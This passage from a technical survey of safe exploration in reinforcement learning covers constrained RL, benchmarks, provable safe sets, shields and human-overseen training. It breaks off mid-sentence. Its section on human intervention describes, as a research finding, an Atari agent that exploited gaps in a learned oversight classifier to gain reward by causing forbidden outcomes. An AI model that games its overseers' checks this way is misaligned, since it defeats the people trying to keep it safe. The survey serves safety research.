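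max over π, min over λ ≥ 0, of J(π) − λ( J_C(π) − d )

The multiplier λ sets how heavily the expression penalises cost. If a policy breaks the limit, the bracket is positive, and the minimisation can make the whole expression arbitrarily low by raising λ. If the policy's cost is below the limit, the minimisation sets λ to zero. If the cost is exactly at the limit, every value of λ gives the same result. A policy that breaks the limit therefore cannot be optimal.

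An algorithm approaches the solution by small steps. It runs the current policy for a batch of episodes and measures the average cost. It then updates the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + η( J_C − d ))

where η is a small step size. With a limit of 25, an average cost of 65 and η = 0.01, the price rises by 0.4. If a later batch costs 15 on average, the price falls by 0.1. After each update, the algorithm shifts the policy towards actions with a higher value of A_R − λA_C, where A_R and A_C are the advantages: how much more reward, or cost, an action brings than the policy's average behaviour in the same state. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* points out that this needs only small changes to the code of a standard algorithm, which helps explain the method's popularity.

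The method has an obvious weakness for safe exploration, which is that the penalty weight λ rises only after the agent has exceeded the limit, so the agent has to cause harm before it learns to avoid it. λ also tends to lag behind the cost. When the cost comes back down to the limit, λ is still at the level it built up during the violations, so the agent keeps becoming more cautious than it needs to be. λ then falls slowly, the agent takes more risks, and the cost exceeds the limit again before λ catches up.

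In the doctoral thesis *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Achiam (2021) reports that a small modification, updating the penalty with a PID controller, made the method much more stable. The plain update responds only to accumulated violations. A PID controller, a standard device in engineering, also responds to the size of the current violation and to how fast the cost is changing, so it can raise the penalty before the cost has gone far over the limit.

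The improvement comes with more settings to tune. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) tested a PID method on a task where a simulated car pushes a box. When the setting for the controller's response to the rate of change was reduced from 1 to 0.001, the average cost rose from 35 to 121 and the violation rate rose from 51% to nearly 100%. On a button-pressing task, the violation rate was above 99% at every setting the researchers tried. They were promoting a rival controller, so they had no incentive to tune this one well. Even so, such sensitivity would be a concern when choosing the setting on a real machine.

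In *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Yu and colleagues (2026) trace part of the instability to the expression itself. For a fixed policy, the expression is linear in λ, so the exact best value of λ is zero if the policy is within the limit and the maximum allowed if the policy is even slightly over it. They call this response "bang-bang" and replace the expression with one whose best value of λ can lie between those two extremes.

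### Keeping every update within the limit

Achiam and colleagues wanted every policy during training to stay within the limit, including the early ones. Their algorithm, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), tries to predict the cost of a new policy before the agent uses it.

CPO first runs the current policy πₖ and records its rewards and costs. From these it estimates the advantages of different actions. For any candidate policy π it can then predict the expected cost as

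J_C(πₖ) + (1/(1−γ)) E[ A_C(s, a) ]

where the states s come from the recorded runs and the actions a from the candidate. Among the candidates whose predicted cost is within d, CPO chooses the one with the highest predicted return.

The method's weakness is that the recorded states all come from the old policy. A robot that starts to lean towards the ledge will soon reach places that policy never visited, and the records contain no information about them. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) explains why the method can still work: at the current policy, the predictions have the correct value and slope, so they are accurate for small changes. CPO therefore considers only candidates whose average KL divergence from πₖ is at most δ. KL divergence is a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, and the set of allowed candidates is called the trust region.

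Achiam and colleagues prove that the new policy's cost can exceed the limit by no more than

√(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)²

where ε is the largest expected cost advantage of the new policy's actions in any state. The proof is sound, but the bound is often too loose to be useful. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, it allows an excess of 140. If each step costs at most 1, the total discounted cost cannot exceed 100 whatever the agent does, so in this case the bound guarantees nothing at all.

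Achiam and colleagues also derive a stricter update that never breaks the limit if the initial policy satisfies it. They set it aside because it would take very small steps when the discount factor γ is close to 1. CPO is a practical approximation to this update, and the program they run approximates CPO. Their abstract claims that CPO guarantees "near-constraint satisfaction at each iteration", but the table by Wachi and colleagues lists CPO as having no safety guarantee during or after training.

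### Safety Gym

In 2019 these methods were hard to compare because each paper used its own tests. Ray and colleagues built Safety Gym, a set of simulated environments, to provide a common test. In each environment, a robot has to reach a series of goals, press a series of buttons or push a box in a cluttered space. The robot is Point (which slides and turns on a plane), Car (which has two driven wheels) or Doggo (which has four legs). Depending on the environment, the agent incurs a cost for entering a hazard area, touching a fragile vase or a pillar, pressing the wrong button, or bumping into a moving object called a gremlin. Three robots, three tasks and two densities of clutter make 18 environments with constraints. The layout changes at random in every episode, so the agent cannot succeed by memorising a route.

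Each step with an unsafe contact adds a cost of 1, and in the experiments the average cost of a 1,000-step episode had to stay below 25. To measure harm during training, Ray and colleagues use the cost rate, the total cost so far divided by the number of steps so far. An agent whose average episode stays within the limit has a cost rate of at most 0.025. They prefer this measure to counting only the cost above the limit because every unsafe contact carries some risk. They admit that it hides swings in cost during training. An agent with a cost of 50 per episode in the first half of training and 0 in the second half gets the same score as one with a cost of 25 throughout.

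The experiments tested PPO and TRPO, two widely used algorithms for training neural-network policies, with and without a Lagrangian penalty. They also tested CPO. The table gives averages over the 18 environments, scaled so that PPO's results equal 1. "Violation" is how far the final policy's average cost exceeded the limit.

| Algorithm | Return | Violation | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
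| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

PPO-Lagrangian came close to meeting the limit but gave up three-quarters of the return. CPO kept most of the return but stayed well over the limit in nearly every environment. Ray and colleagues rank any agent that breaks the limit below any agent that meets it, so the Lagrangian methods win easily. The result contradicted the original CPO paper, whose lead author, Achiam, also worked on this study. Ray and colleagues suspect that approximation errors matter more in these harder environments. They also left out a component of the original algorithm that predicted failures, which may account for some of the difference.

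The Lagrangian agents were safe partly because they did very little, and a robot that doesn't get anywhere rarely bumps into anything. With the four-legged robot, PPO-Lagrangian's average return was 0.0 and TRPO-Lagrangian's was 0.054, although the same robot learned to walk well without constraints.

The limit is also lenient by the standards of real machinery. The Point and Car robots trained for 10 million steps, so even a run that met the target cost rate of 0.025 throughout could include 250,000 unsafe contacts. Safety Gym measures how well an algorithm controls the frequency of minor harm, not whether an agent can avoid a harm that must never happen.

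### Benchmarks and algorithms since then

Most current work uses Safety-Gymnasium, which *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* describes as a modern successor to Safety Gym that keeps its design philosophy and adds more varied tasks and better simulation. *SafeOR-Gym* (2025) applies the same algorithms to operations research, the mathematics of planning and scheduling, instead of robots. CPO is one of the eight algorithms it tests, so CPO is still a standard point of comparison despite its poor results in Safety Gym.

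The widest recent comparison uses *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that runs on graphics processors and trains agents up to 200 times faster than earlier benchmarks. It has eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, or 24 settings. Each agent trained for 500 million steps, and its final policy counted as safe if its average cost was below 25.

| Method | How it treats cost | Settings with the highest safe reward | Settings where it was safe |
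|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ignores it | 2 | 12% |
| PPOCost | Subtracts it from the reward | 1 | 50% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | Adjusts a price | 2 | 96% |
| PPO-PID | Adjusts a price with a PID controller | 1 | 79% |
| PPO-Sauté | Adds the remaining budget to the state | 1 | 25% |
| P3O | Raises a penalty after violations | 8 | 71% |
| FOCOPS | Restricts each policy update | 6 | 83% |
| CRPO | Alternates between raising reward and lowering cost | 3 | 58% |

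No method is best on both safety and reward. PPO-Lagrangian is again the safest but earns low rewards, as before. P3O most often achieves the highest reward among safe policies, but it exceeds the limit in more than a quarter of the settings.

PPOCost uses the fixed penalty that Ray and colleagues argued against, and its results support them. It was safe in 88% of the easiest settings, 38% of the middle ones and 25% of the hardest, so a trade-off that worked in simple environments stopped working as the hazards multiplied. More surprisingly, PPO-Sauté, which tracks a remaining budget with the aim of meeting the limit in every episode, behaved much like an agent with no constraint in most tasks. Its strict definition of safety helped little because the algorithm could not satisfy it.

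Tomilin and colleagues also give reasons to distrust older comparisons. Training involves chance, so researchers repeat it with different random seeds. With three seeds, the number Ray and colleagues used, the typical margin of error on a final score was about 40% of the score. With five, it was 22%. Tuning matters just as much. Changing one general PPO setting, unrelated to safety, more than doubled the reward of three methods on the box-pushing task and moved them ahead of FOCOPS, which had been beating them. The gap between Lagrangian methods and CPO in Safety Gym was large and consistent enough to be credible despite these problems, but a difference of a few percentage points in a recent paper may mean very little.

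Most real robots do not receive the exact positions of everything around them. When the agents had to learn from camera images instead of exact measurements, they earned less reward and had more trouble staying within the limit. On five of the eight tasks, no method learned anything useful from images, even without constraints.

New algorithms still target the old problems. *CSPO* (2026) measures how quickly its method gets back within the limit after a violation and how well it dampens oscillation, on nine tasks and against eleven earlier algorithms. In *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025), two established methods had higher returns than the paper's own but never found a policy that met the limit. *SB-TRPO* (2025) sets a stricter limit of zero. Because costs in these environments are never negative, an average of zero requires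 zero cost in practically every episode, so the limit on expected cost becomes an almost-sure one. This is closer to what most people mean by "safe", and it removes the tolerance of 25 unsafe steps per episode that the other results rely on.

### Who writes the cost function

All these experiments take the cost function as given. Ray and colleagues discuss the objection that constrained reinforcement learning is therefore "simply moving the alignment problem around instead of solving it". The alignment problem is the problem of getting an agent to behave as its user intends, and a large part of it is that designers write rewards that fail to capture what they want. The objection is that designers can make the same mistake when they write costs.

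In the easier version of Safety Gym's goal task, for example, the room contains a vase, but the cost function doesn't count hitting it. An agent could knock the vase over in every episode and still have a perfect safety record. The omission is deliberate and keeps the task simple, but the results would be the same if the designer had forgotten the vase. The benchmark results can't reveal this kind of gap because Safety Gym uses the same cost function to train and evaluate the agent.

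Ray and colleagues reply that nobody has to write the cost function by hand, because the techniques for learning a reward function from human judgements can also learn a cost function. They add that separating what to do from what to avoid should make it easier to learn what to avoid, since the algorithm has fewer possibilities to search. This second claim is another conjecture, and their experiments use only hand-written costs.

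With this reply, the approach loses some of its original appeal, which was that a designer could simply state the requirement. But the objection is no longer a reason to reject limits in particular, because the agent has to weigh harm against its task no matter who decides what counts as harm or how they express it. The evidence from CRAX suggests that a limit works better for this than a fixed penalty.

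Even with a perfect cost function, the agent would have to discover where the costs are. Standard algorithms need new violations to keep learning, so Ray and colleagues saw more promise in agents that remember past violations or can predict the result of an action before they take it.

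## Safety proved before each step

If a Mars rover slides into a crater, its operators have lost it, even if its expected cost was within the limit. In *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2023) use planetary exploration to argue that satisfying a limit on average is not enough when one violation can be catastrophic. They want the agent to rule out a violation, at least with high probability, before it acts.

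To rule out a violation in advance, a method must assume something about states the agent has never visited. Some methods assume that safety changes gradually between nearby states and work outwards from a safe starting point. Others start with a model of the environment or a ready-made rule and check each action against it.

### Growing a safe set

Suppose the robot by the ledge can measure a safety margin, which is zero or more wherever it is safe to stand. The margin is 1 at the robot's starting point and can fall by at most 0.5 per metre. Two metres away it is at least 1 − 0.5 × 2 = 0, so everywhere within 2 metres is safe. The robot walks to the edge of this region and measures a margin of 0.6, so it can safely go another 0.6 / 0.5 = 1.2 metres. If the next measurement is 0.1, it can go only another 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2 metres. Its steps get shorter as it nears the ledge, and it can locate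 the ledge without falling.

The certified states form the safe set. The bound on how fast the margin can change is called a Lipschitz constant, L. A state x joins the set if the set already contains a state z such that

l(z) − L · d(x, z) ≥ 0

where d(x, z) is the distance between them and l(z) is the lowest plausible margin at z. Sensors are noisy, so the algorithm can't take a reading at face value. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that expects nearby states to have similar values and gives each state an estimate μ and a standard deviation σ. The lower bound is l = μ − wσ, where w sets the degree of caution. For example, an estimate of 0.8 with σ = 0.1 and w = 2 gives the 0.6 used above.

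*Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025) traces this approach to SafeOpt, a 2015 algorithm for tasks such as tuning a machine's controller. SafeOpt starts from settings already known to be safe and tries only those whose lower bound is above a threshold. It can switch directly between any two settings, but a robot has to pass through the states in between. SafeMDP, the algorithm in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, therefore also requires that the robot can reach a new state from the safe set and return through certified states. This keeps Moldovan and Abbeel's requirement that the robot be able to return, and adds a limit on harm along the way.

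SafeMDP also chooses where to measure. It looks for safe states where an optimistic measurement would certify a new state as safe, picks the one with the most uncertain safety value, and takes the shortest certified path there. It stops when further measurements could add little. The proof shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the robot never enters an unsafe state. With the same probability, it finds every state it could have reached safely, up to a chosen accuracy, after a finite number of measurements. The proof assumes that the result of each action is known exactly and only the safety of each state is uncertain.

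The main test used real height data from an area of Mars measuring 120 by 70 metres, with a hill too steep to climb and a crater the rover could not leave. SafeMDP explored over 80% of the safely reachable area without an unsafe action. A version that did not check for a way back soon got stuck, and one that ignored the limit on slopes crossed the crater's edge and attempted an unsafe move. A third version, which kept both safety conditions but did not look for readings that would enlarge the safe set, stayed safe but explored little.

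However, the rover in this test did not have the protection of the proof. The proof sets w to the square root of

β = 2B + 300γ log³(t/δ)

where t is the number of measurements, B limits how irregular the safety function can be, and γ measures how much the readings can reveal. Even with B and γ both set to 1, 100 measurements and δ = 0.05 give a w of about 363. A rover that needed its estimates to clear the threshold by 363 standard deviations would hardly move. The experiment set β to 2, so w was about 1.4. Under the model's own assumptions, a move that only just passes that test has about an 8% chance of breaking the threshold. The rover had some slack, because the threshold was a slope of 25 degrees and it could climb 30.

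### From states to whole policies

SafeMDP tries to map the whole safe region, including parts the robot doesn't need. In *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning*, Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2019) instead let an ordinary planner propose a destination. Their algorithm, GoOSE, then takes safe measurements relevant to that destination until it can certify it as safe or rule it out. In 64 simulated Mars scenarios, GoOSE needed 30% as many measurements as SafeMDP to find a first safe path. GoOSE has a similar proof of safety, but the experiments again used a fixed w, this time 3, and left out the Lipschitz constant, which Turchetta and colleagues describe as hard to estimate for an unknown function.

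These algorithms work on a map with a manageable number of states. *ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) instead builds a safe set of policies. Its agent learns a model of how its actions change the environment and keeps track of every version of the model that fits the data. A policy is safe if its expected cost stays within the limit even under the worst of these models. The agent first runs the safe policies it expects to learn most from, which narrows down the possible models and lets more policies into the set. It then switches to maximising reward.

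The proof shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost of every episode during learning stays within the limit. This guarantee is weaker than the Mars example requires because it limits only the expected cost.

In small pendulum and cart-pole tasks, ActSafe incurred no safety cost during learning. Without the worst-case check, the same algorithm was unsafe but reached a higher final reward. For robots that learn from camera images, As and colleagues replace the Gaussian process with a group of neural networks. An untrained network can't predict danger, so the agent first collects data for 200,000 steps with no penalty for unsafe behavior. After that, it exceeded the cost limit much less than the other methods tested, with slightly less reward than one of them. Those 200,000 steps are under 5% of the data and might be acceptable in a padded room with a supervisor, but a proof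 of safe exploration is supposed to cover this early period, when the agent has the least information about what is dangerous.

### Where the constants come from

Fiedler and colleagues report that, as far as they know, every earlier implementation of a SafeOpt-type algorithm replaced the value of w required by the proof with a rule-of-thumb value, usually 2, and so lost the guarantee. Their simulations show that this can cause safety violations even in fairly easy problems.

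A newer formula avoids the absurd figure of 363 and gives values of w only slightly larger than the usual rules of thumb. But it still needs a bound on the function's "RKHS norm", which measures how irregular the function is by the standards of the Gaussian process. According to *PACSBO* (2024), the algorithm can be overly cautious if this bound is too high and unsafe if it is too low. Fiedler and colleagues know of no way to derive a bound from ordinary engineering knowledge, and their earlier, longer paper on the same work, *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), calls this a central obstacle to real-world use.

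One proposal bases safety only on a Lipschitz constant and a limit on sensor noise, which an engineer might get from physics or a detailed simulation. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) argues that Lipschitz constants are about as hard to estimate as the norm. It instead over-estimates the norm from data and proves that the resulting algorithm is safe.

It seems better to ask an engineer for a Lipschitz constant, because it has a physical meaning that someone can dispute. For example, a surveyor could check the claim that the margin never falls by more than 0.5 per metre. If the true figure were 0.8, the margin 2 metres from the start could be as low as −0.6, and the algorithm could certify a step that leads to a fall. Estimating the constant from data still requires trust in an assumption about what lies between the readings, since no finite set of readings can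 rule out a narrow pit between two of them.

### Checking actions with a shield

A designer who already has a model of the danger can use it to identify safe actions instead of growing a safe set. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2018) places a component called a shield between the agent and its environment. The designer supplies a model of everything that affects safety and writes the safety specification in temporal logic, a language for statements about what must hold over time. Before learning starts, a computer uses both to work out which actions are safe in each state.

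Suppose a tank must never hold more than 10 litres. An open tap adds up to 2 litres per step and must stay open for three steps, and the drain may be blocked. If the agent opens the tap when the tank holds 5 litres, the level could reach 11, so the shield forbids opening it above 4 litres. To find such rules, the computer marks every state that breaks the formula, then every state from which the system could end up in a marked one whatever the agent does, and repeats this second step until it finds no more. The marks resemble the "supercritical" label in Hans and colleagues' gas turbine work, but they are derived from a model, whereas the gas turbine agent had to estimate danger from experience.

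A shield can give the agent a list of permitted actions, or let it choose freely and correct any unsafe choice. Either way, the safety proof doesn't have to cover the agent's neural network, because the shield blocks any action that would break the safety rule, such as one that would make a tank overflow.

In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2023) sort provably safe methods by how they prevent unsafe actions. The system can replace an unsafe action with a safe one, move it to the nearest safe action, or hide unsafe actions so that the agent never proposes them. They tested all three on a simulated pendulum and a small drone. Replacement performed best, even though it is simple to build, and training improved when the agent received a small penalty each time the safety check intervened.

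*GUARDIAN* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies the nearest-action approach to Atari video games. A rule g(s, a) equals 1 if action a is allowed in state s and 0 otherwise. The agent can propose any action, and the Guardian carries out the closest allowed action. The agent considers only allowed actions when it estimates future rewards, so it doesn't plan around actions it can't take.

In this case, safety did not reduce reward. Across 26 games, the method's average score, scaled so that a human player gets 1, was 3.02, against 2.07 for the algorithm it builds on. Removing the Guardian lowered the score in all six games where Cai and colleagues tried it, for instance from 286 to 172 in Amidar. This may be because losing a life in these games also loses points, so playing safely mostly increases reward too. Safety and reward would conflict for a delivery robot that saves time by taking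 unsafe shortcuts.

The safety results are harder to interpret. In a replay test on the game Seaquest, the median time to the first violation was 9,634 steps, compared with 4,156 for the best alternative. But if only safe actions are carried out, there should be no violations. Either the rule did not cover everything the test counted as a violation, or the test ran the learned policy without its guard. The accompanying proof does not explain the violations, because it assumes that the allowed actions are safe and shows only that learning settles on the best policy among them.

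### An emergency stop

Shields and safe sets both allow an action only if its worst plausible result is acceptable. Wachi and colleagues build on this in what they call the generalised safe exploration problem:

maximise expected return subject to Pr[ g(sₕ, aₕ) ≤ bₕ ] = 1 at every step h

Here g is the cost of an action, which the agent doesn't know in advance, and bₕ is the limit for step h, which the agent learns only on reaching that step. The requirement applies during training too. It is the most general of the almost-sure limits in the 2024 survey by Wachi, Shen and Sui, but it does not cover limits on average cost.

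The MASE algorithm estimates the cost μ of each action, along with an error bound Γ, and allows an action only if μ + Γ is within the limit. If the limit is 0.3, MASE allows an action with an estimated cost of 0.25 and an error bound of 0.02, since the sum is 0.27. It rejects an action with a lower estimated cost of 0.2 if the error bound is also 0.2, since the sum is 0.4.

If no action passes, the agent uses an emergency stop, which ends the episode and returns it to the start. The move that led to the stop receives a penalty of c/Γ, where c is a constant and Γ is the smallest error bound among the available actions. With c = 1, the penalty is 2 when Γ is 0.5 and 20 when Γ is 0.05, so the penalty is smaller for stops that may have been unnecessary. The algorithm recalculates old penalties as its estimates improve. Wachi and colleagues prove that, if the error bounds hold, the agent stays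 safe with probability at least 1 − δ. If the bounds also become tight enough and c is large enough, the best policy under these penalties is also the best policy under the original limit.

MASE stops an episode before a violation, and that timing matters. The paper also tests an algorithm that ends the episode immediately after a violation. Its average reward and cost curves were similar to MASE's, but it broke the limit in most episodes, while MASE never did.

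The main experiments tested MASE on two Safety Gym tasks, with obstacles in fixed positions so that a safe solution always existed. MASE kept the total discounted cost of every episode within a limit of 20. TRPO, its Lagrangian version and CPO repeatedly exceeded the limit, and Sauté RL exceeded it in some episodes. MASE's final policy earned less reward than the others. In a separate test on 100 random grid worlds with changing limits, an older method broke the limit in 87, while MASE broke none and earned 2.4 times as much reward.

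The Safety Gym result is weaker evidence than it looks. Each step has a cost of at most 1, so MASE allows every action until less than 1 of the budget remains. The cost estimates matter only after that point, and the agent stops if they are too uncertain. The experiment therefore depends heavily on the stop. Over 500 episodes, the Point robot used it 154 times and the Car robot used it 397 times. The Car robot still used it 46 times in the last 100 episodes.

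In a simulator, the stop action is a reset. The proof requires a stop action that works from any state and always returns the agent safely to the start, so it assumes that a safe return is always possible. Moldovan and Abbeel's whole paper is about when that is true. A helicopter in flight has no such action. Wachi and colleagues call this a major limitation and suggest that the agent could learn to return by itself, as in the work of Eysenbach and colleagues, but a learned reset can fail, while the proof needs a guaranteed one.

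| Method | Safe start | What it relies on to predict danger | What counts as unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt | Some safe settings | Bounds on smoothness and noise | A score below a threshold |
| SafeMDP, GoOSE | Connected safe states | The same bounds, and a map of where actions lead | A margin below a threshold |
| ActSafe | At least one safe policy | Bounds on how the environment behaves | Expected cost above a limit |
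| Shield | A state from which the rule can hold | A model of everything that affects safety | Breaking a logical formula |
| Guardian | An allowed action in every state | A ready-made rule for each action | Breaking that rule |
| MASE | A safe state, and a stop that always returns there | Correct error bounds on cost | A step that costs more than its limit |

Learners that have no safe start or model need a different kind of guarantee.

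### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose extending this approach to advanced AI in general. In their framework, a world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. In the water tank example, the worst-case tap belongs to the world model, the formula about 10 litres is the specification, and the calculation that gives the 4-litre rule is the proof. The approach is attractive because a proof covers every situation in the model, while tests only sample the situations a system might face.

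Such a proof shows that the agent will meet the specification as written with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that the starting point is safe, the model or the bounds are correct, the sensors behave as assumed and the software implements the algorithm correctly. The δ covers only the chance of failure when those assumptions hold. If δ is 0.001 but there is a 10% chance that the smoothness bound is wrong, the proof can only support the claim that the probability of failure is at most about 10.1%. Nearly all of that comes from the possible error in the bound, which the proof does not examine. Treating the proof as a guarantee of safety also assumes that the specification covers every harm that matters.

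Critics of the programme focus on the model. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) argues that proofs are about symbols and hold in the physical world only as far as the model matches it. He doubts that anyone can build a good enough model for the threats that worry people most. Proving a DNA sequence harmless, for example, would require an extraordinarily accurate model of the human body.

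Dalrymple and colleagues partly answer this by allowing a world model to be uncertain or deliberately pessimistic. The model has to include the truth among its possibilities but doesn't have to identify which one is true. The tank's model, for example, allows for a blocked drain, and the agent can still do its job. But pessimism can leave an agent with no permitted actions. SafeMDP's proof required a margin of hundreds of standard deviations, and the Car robot was still stopping in nearly half its episodes at the end of training. A model of a city or a human body that is broad enough to be reliable might forbid almost everything.

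Dalrymple has directed a £59 million programme on these ideas, called Safeguarded AI, at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. It has aimed at bounded applications such as electricity grids, which seems sensible because engineers already have good models of them. Safe exploration research suggests that moving beyond such cases will be slow, since in 2025 researchers were still disputing how to justify a single constant when tuning one controller.

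## Safety judged by people during training

An agent can learn under an overseer, a person who watches it and can block, correct or rate what it does. An action is then unsafe if the overseer judges it to be unsafe. A driving instructor works in a similar way, watching the learner and grabbing the wheel if the car drifts towards a cyclist, without first proving that the learner will stay on the road or listing everything that could go wrong in the lesson.

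*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) defines an action as catastrophic if the human overseer deems it unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training. Saunders and colleagues deliberately give no more formal definition. They expect the overseer to distinguish catastrophic actions from merely bad ones, for example by tolerating a car that drives too slowly while it learns but not one that hits a pedestrian even once.

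### The case for asking people

People can often recognise harm they could not define. Leike and Reddy (2019), in *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours*, give the example of an agent that writes an embarrassing email to its user's boss. A list of forbidden words would block harmless messages and let some awful ones through, but most people would spot the problem if they read the draft. Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, want to assume only that a person can recognise when a sequence of events contains an unsafe state or is heading towards one, whereas some other methods need a written constraint, a smooth environment or a list of unsafe states. They also think learning safety from people is the version of the problem that matters most in the long run, because designers easily get written rules wrong.

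People also judge an action in its context. A kitchen robot can safely move a knife towards a carrot, but not if a child is reaching for the carrot. A designer could add a rule about children, and then one about pets, but would have to think of each case beforehand. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with the trolley problem, in which a train will hit several people unless the driver diverts it onto a track where it will hit one. The rules "hit as few people as possible" and "never steer towards anyone" lead to the same action whenever the other track is empty, so a designer who has only such ordinary cases in mind may never notice that they differ. Reddy and colleagues' method would find the unusual case and ask the user about it.

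The argument most relevant to exploration is that a person can warn the robot by the ledge before it falls. On its own, the robot learns the penalty for a fall only by falling. People can know about a harm without having suffered it. Saunders and colleagues note, for example, that chemists avoid certain chemicals to which no human has ever been exposed.

### Blocking catastrophic actions

Saunders and colleagues propose a scheme called human intervention reinforcement learning (HIRL). At each step, the overseer sees the current state and the agent's proposed action. If the action is catastrophic, the overseer sends a safe action to the environment instead, and the agent receives a penalty in place of its reward. The software records each state, each proposed action and whether the overseer blocked it.

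Nobody can watch an agent for 100 million steps, so Saunders and colleagues use these records to train a classifier, the Blocker, to imitate the overseer's decisions. Once the Blocker does well on records held back from its training, it permanently replaces the overseer. It does the same job as a shield, but its constraint is learned, so there is no proof that it will catch every unsafe action.

The Blocker gives each action a score and blocks those above a threshold. Because a missed catastrophe is much worse than a needless block, the researchers can start with a very low threshold, which blocks many safe actions too, and raise it only until the agent can learn the task.

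They tested HIRL on three Atari games. No outcome in an Atari game is truly catastrophic, so they picked one in each game to treat as if it were:

- in Pong, moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen
- in Space Invaders, shooting the player's own defensive barriers
- in Road Runner, where a bird flees a coyote, losing a life on Level 1

An overseer can prevent all of these at the last moment. Losing a point in Pong would have been harder to prevent, because the decisive mistake may come hundreds of frames earlier. Two of the researchers acted as overseers for about four and a half hours, with the game slowed down. The Blocker then took over for 12 to 24 hours at normal speed.

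Without oversight, the agent caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With HIRL it caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner the death rate fell from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001, which is still about 100 deaths per million frames.

Saunders and colleagues also tried giving the agent the penalties without blocking its actions. This agent caused far fewer catastrophes than one with no oversight, but it never stopped causing them. In Pong the reason was catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses what it learned earlier as it learns new things. Even after an agent had mastered the game, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action kept drifting between one in a billion and 0.3. When the researchers switched learning off, the rate of attempted catastrophes dropped from 0.012 per episode to 0.003. It dropped to zero when the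 agent also always took its most probable action. So a large penalty may fail even after the agent has experienced it, and the Blocker has to stay in place as long as the agent is learning.

The Pong Blocker also worked on agents it had not been trained with, including one that had previously earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone.

### An agent that found the gaps

The trouble in Road Runner arose because an agent that dies at the right moment repeats part of Level 1, where it can earn more points than on Level 2. The agent therefore benefits from any death that the Blocker fails to prevent.

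An early version of the Blocker kept deaths rare for 16 million frames. Then the agent found a new way to die by running along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waiting there for the coyote. The Blocker did not prevent this, presumably because the position was unlike anything in its training data. The death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the 20,000 training frames, and the retrained Blocker reduced the rate from 0.002 deaths per frame to 0.0001.

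In Road Runner, anyone watching would have seen that the bird was about to die. The Blocker failed because it imitated the overseers imperfectly and the agent had millions of frames in which to come across its mistakes. The Blocker's job was probably easier in Pong, where the normal game doesn't reward the agent for entering the forbidden zone. Road Runner is a more realistic test because the agent can gain reward by causing harm, like the delivery robot that saves time by taking unsafe shortcuts.

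### The cost of watching

Saunders and colleagues estimate the overseer's time as

C = t × ρ × N

where N is the number of catastrophes the Blocker needs to see in its training data, ρ is the number of observations for each such catastrophe, and t is the time a person takes over each observation. In Pong, N was 120, ρ was 166 and t was 0.8 seconds, which comes to a little over four hours.

The total was that low only because the beginner agent kept attempting the catastrophe. After 200,000 frames it had mostly learned not to, and ρ rose to about 100,000. If the agent had been that careful from the start, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days. A safer agent therefore takes longer to supervise, because the overseer has to watch more uneventful play between examples.

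A person must also watch for longer when dangers are rare or distant. In another Atari game, Montezuma's Revenge, the player can die by walking off ledges, and an agent might need 100 million frames to reach every room that has them. Saunders and colleagues estimate that watching would take a year or more. At the Pong rate of 0.8 seconds per frame, that would be about two and a half years without a break. They conclude that their version of HIRL would not scale to other Atari games or to anything more complex. It also cannot work where events happen too fast for a person to intervene.

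They suggest several remedies. The agent could look for catastrophes early in training, so that the overseer quickly sees many examples. Overseers could explain why an action is catastrophic as well as blocking it, which might let the Blocker learn from fewer examples. Or the overseer could take breaks while the agent is in familiar situations, provided that the algorithm always calls for help before a new kind of catastrophe. There are now theorems about this problem. Six years later, *A Human-Centered Safe Robot Reinforcement Learning Framework with Interactive Behaviors* (Gu, Kshirsagar and colleagues, 2023) still described the labour needed for complex real-world tasks as prohibitive. It proposes that robots and people should question each other, with the robot explaining its behaviour, but offers no experiment to show how much time this would save.

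### Rating imagined behaviour

Leike and Reddy point out that earlier methods of learning from feedback asked people to rate what the agent had done, so the agent had to visit an unsafe state before anyone could tell it that the state was unsafe. Reddy and colleagues propose ReQueST (short for "reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization"), which instead shows people invented behaviour, including imaginary catastrophes.

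The method begins by training a neural network to predict the next state from the current state and action, using recordings of earlier behaviour that contain no rewards. This model serves as a rough simulator of the environment. When the states are images, a second network compresses each one into a short list of numbers, and the model makes its predictions in that compressed form.

The algorithm then searches for an imaginary trajectory τ, a sequence of states and actions, that maximises

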